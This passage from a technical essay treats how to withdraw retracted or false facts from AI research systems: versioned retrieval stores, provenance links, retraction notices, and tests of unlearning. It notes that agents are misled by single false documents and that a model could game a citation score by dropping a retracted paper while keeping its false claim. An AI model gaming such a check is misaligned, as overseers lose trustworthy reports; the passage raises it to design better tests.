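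The store has to supply such labels because models don't reliably detect that a document is out of date. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) warns that an AI agent will use a result without recognising that newer work has superseded it. Agents can still be misled when the correction is filed next to the error. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested agents that search for documents and write up what they find. A single plausible document with a false conclusion often misled them on tasks they had previously solved, in some cases after they had retrieved the decisive evidence against it. Lookups should therefore return only the current version unless the user asks for the history.

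This arrangement would suit the Scientist AI unusually well. Bengio and colleagues allow the surrounding software to look things up in databases, provided that new documents go through contextualization first. Leaving aside what the choice of records itself reveals, the ideal posterior is the same whether F is in the training data or in the context of the question, because both mean conditioning on F:

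P₀(y | F and the rest of D)

Engineers could then withdraw F by no longer supplying it, and could measure its effect on any answer by asking the question with and without F. But queries have a limited length, so only a few records fit, and the network learns no general patterns from records it never trains on. It would be sensible to train on large bodies of readings, where a few errors matter little, and keep influential individual results, such as toxicity values, in the store.

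Withdrawing a fact from the store removes the mention, the fact and its consequences from future answers, but only if the fact was never also in the training data. If the fact is also in the verified tier, the Predictor's target for it is still 1, whatever the store contains. Reports that people wrote from earlier answers stay wrong until somebody corrects them.

### What a withdrawal procedure would need

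Every record needs a stable identifier. Thelwall and colleagues had trouble matching retracted papers across two databases. Some journals publish a retraction as a separate document with its own identifier, and the databases garble symbols in titles (a β can become "i2"). Duplicates remained after they cleaned the data. For measurements, identifiers should also cover the sample, the instrument and the calibration, since a swapped sample may invalidate one row of a table without affecting the rest of the paper.

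Each fact needs a link to its source, and each derived fact needs links to the facts it was derived from, as in the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s. Summaries and practice questions that software generated for training should have these links too.

The system also has to receive notices in a form that software can read. PubMed, the US index of medical research, marks retracted articles in its publication type field, and *Pub-Guard-LLM* (Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2025) used that field to label more than 12,000 articles. But a yes-or-no label is too crude, because an article's status can take several forms. Among 219 prominent cases that Thelwall and colleagues checked, 144 had an ordinary retraction notice, 26 had been retracted and then replaced or republished, 16 had an expression of concern, and one had been retracted and later reinstated. A notice should also state what went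 wrong, because a dispute over authorship doesn't affect the measurements. Journals often take years to retract an article, so the store also needs a status for results under investigation, which would reduce their weight in the meantime.

Finally, someone has to test whether the withdrawal worked. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for AI systems that do research:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all papers cited as support)

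A system that cites 20 papers, including one retracted paper that it doesn't flag, scores 0.95. This is a useful check on citations, but a model could score 1 by omitting the retracted paper while retaining its false claim. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) goes further by having a second language model try to infer the deleted fact from what the first one retains. To choose questions, testers could use the model that Shah, Hu and Le trained in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) to predict which prompts are likely to bring a fact back after unlearning.

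After a false measurement is withdrawn, the most important questions to ask the model are about the measurement's consequences. In the earlier example of people falling ill near a factory, the false record raised the probability of an infection from 25% to 83%, so a successful withdrawal should return it to 25%. The probability of Ana's claim about the food dye should rise from 63% back to 86%. The model should still treat the town's water as safe if separate tests support that. Researchers won't know the real figures in advance, but for a small model they can find them by training a second copy without the record and asking both copies the same questions.
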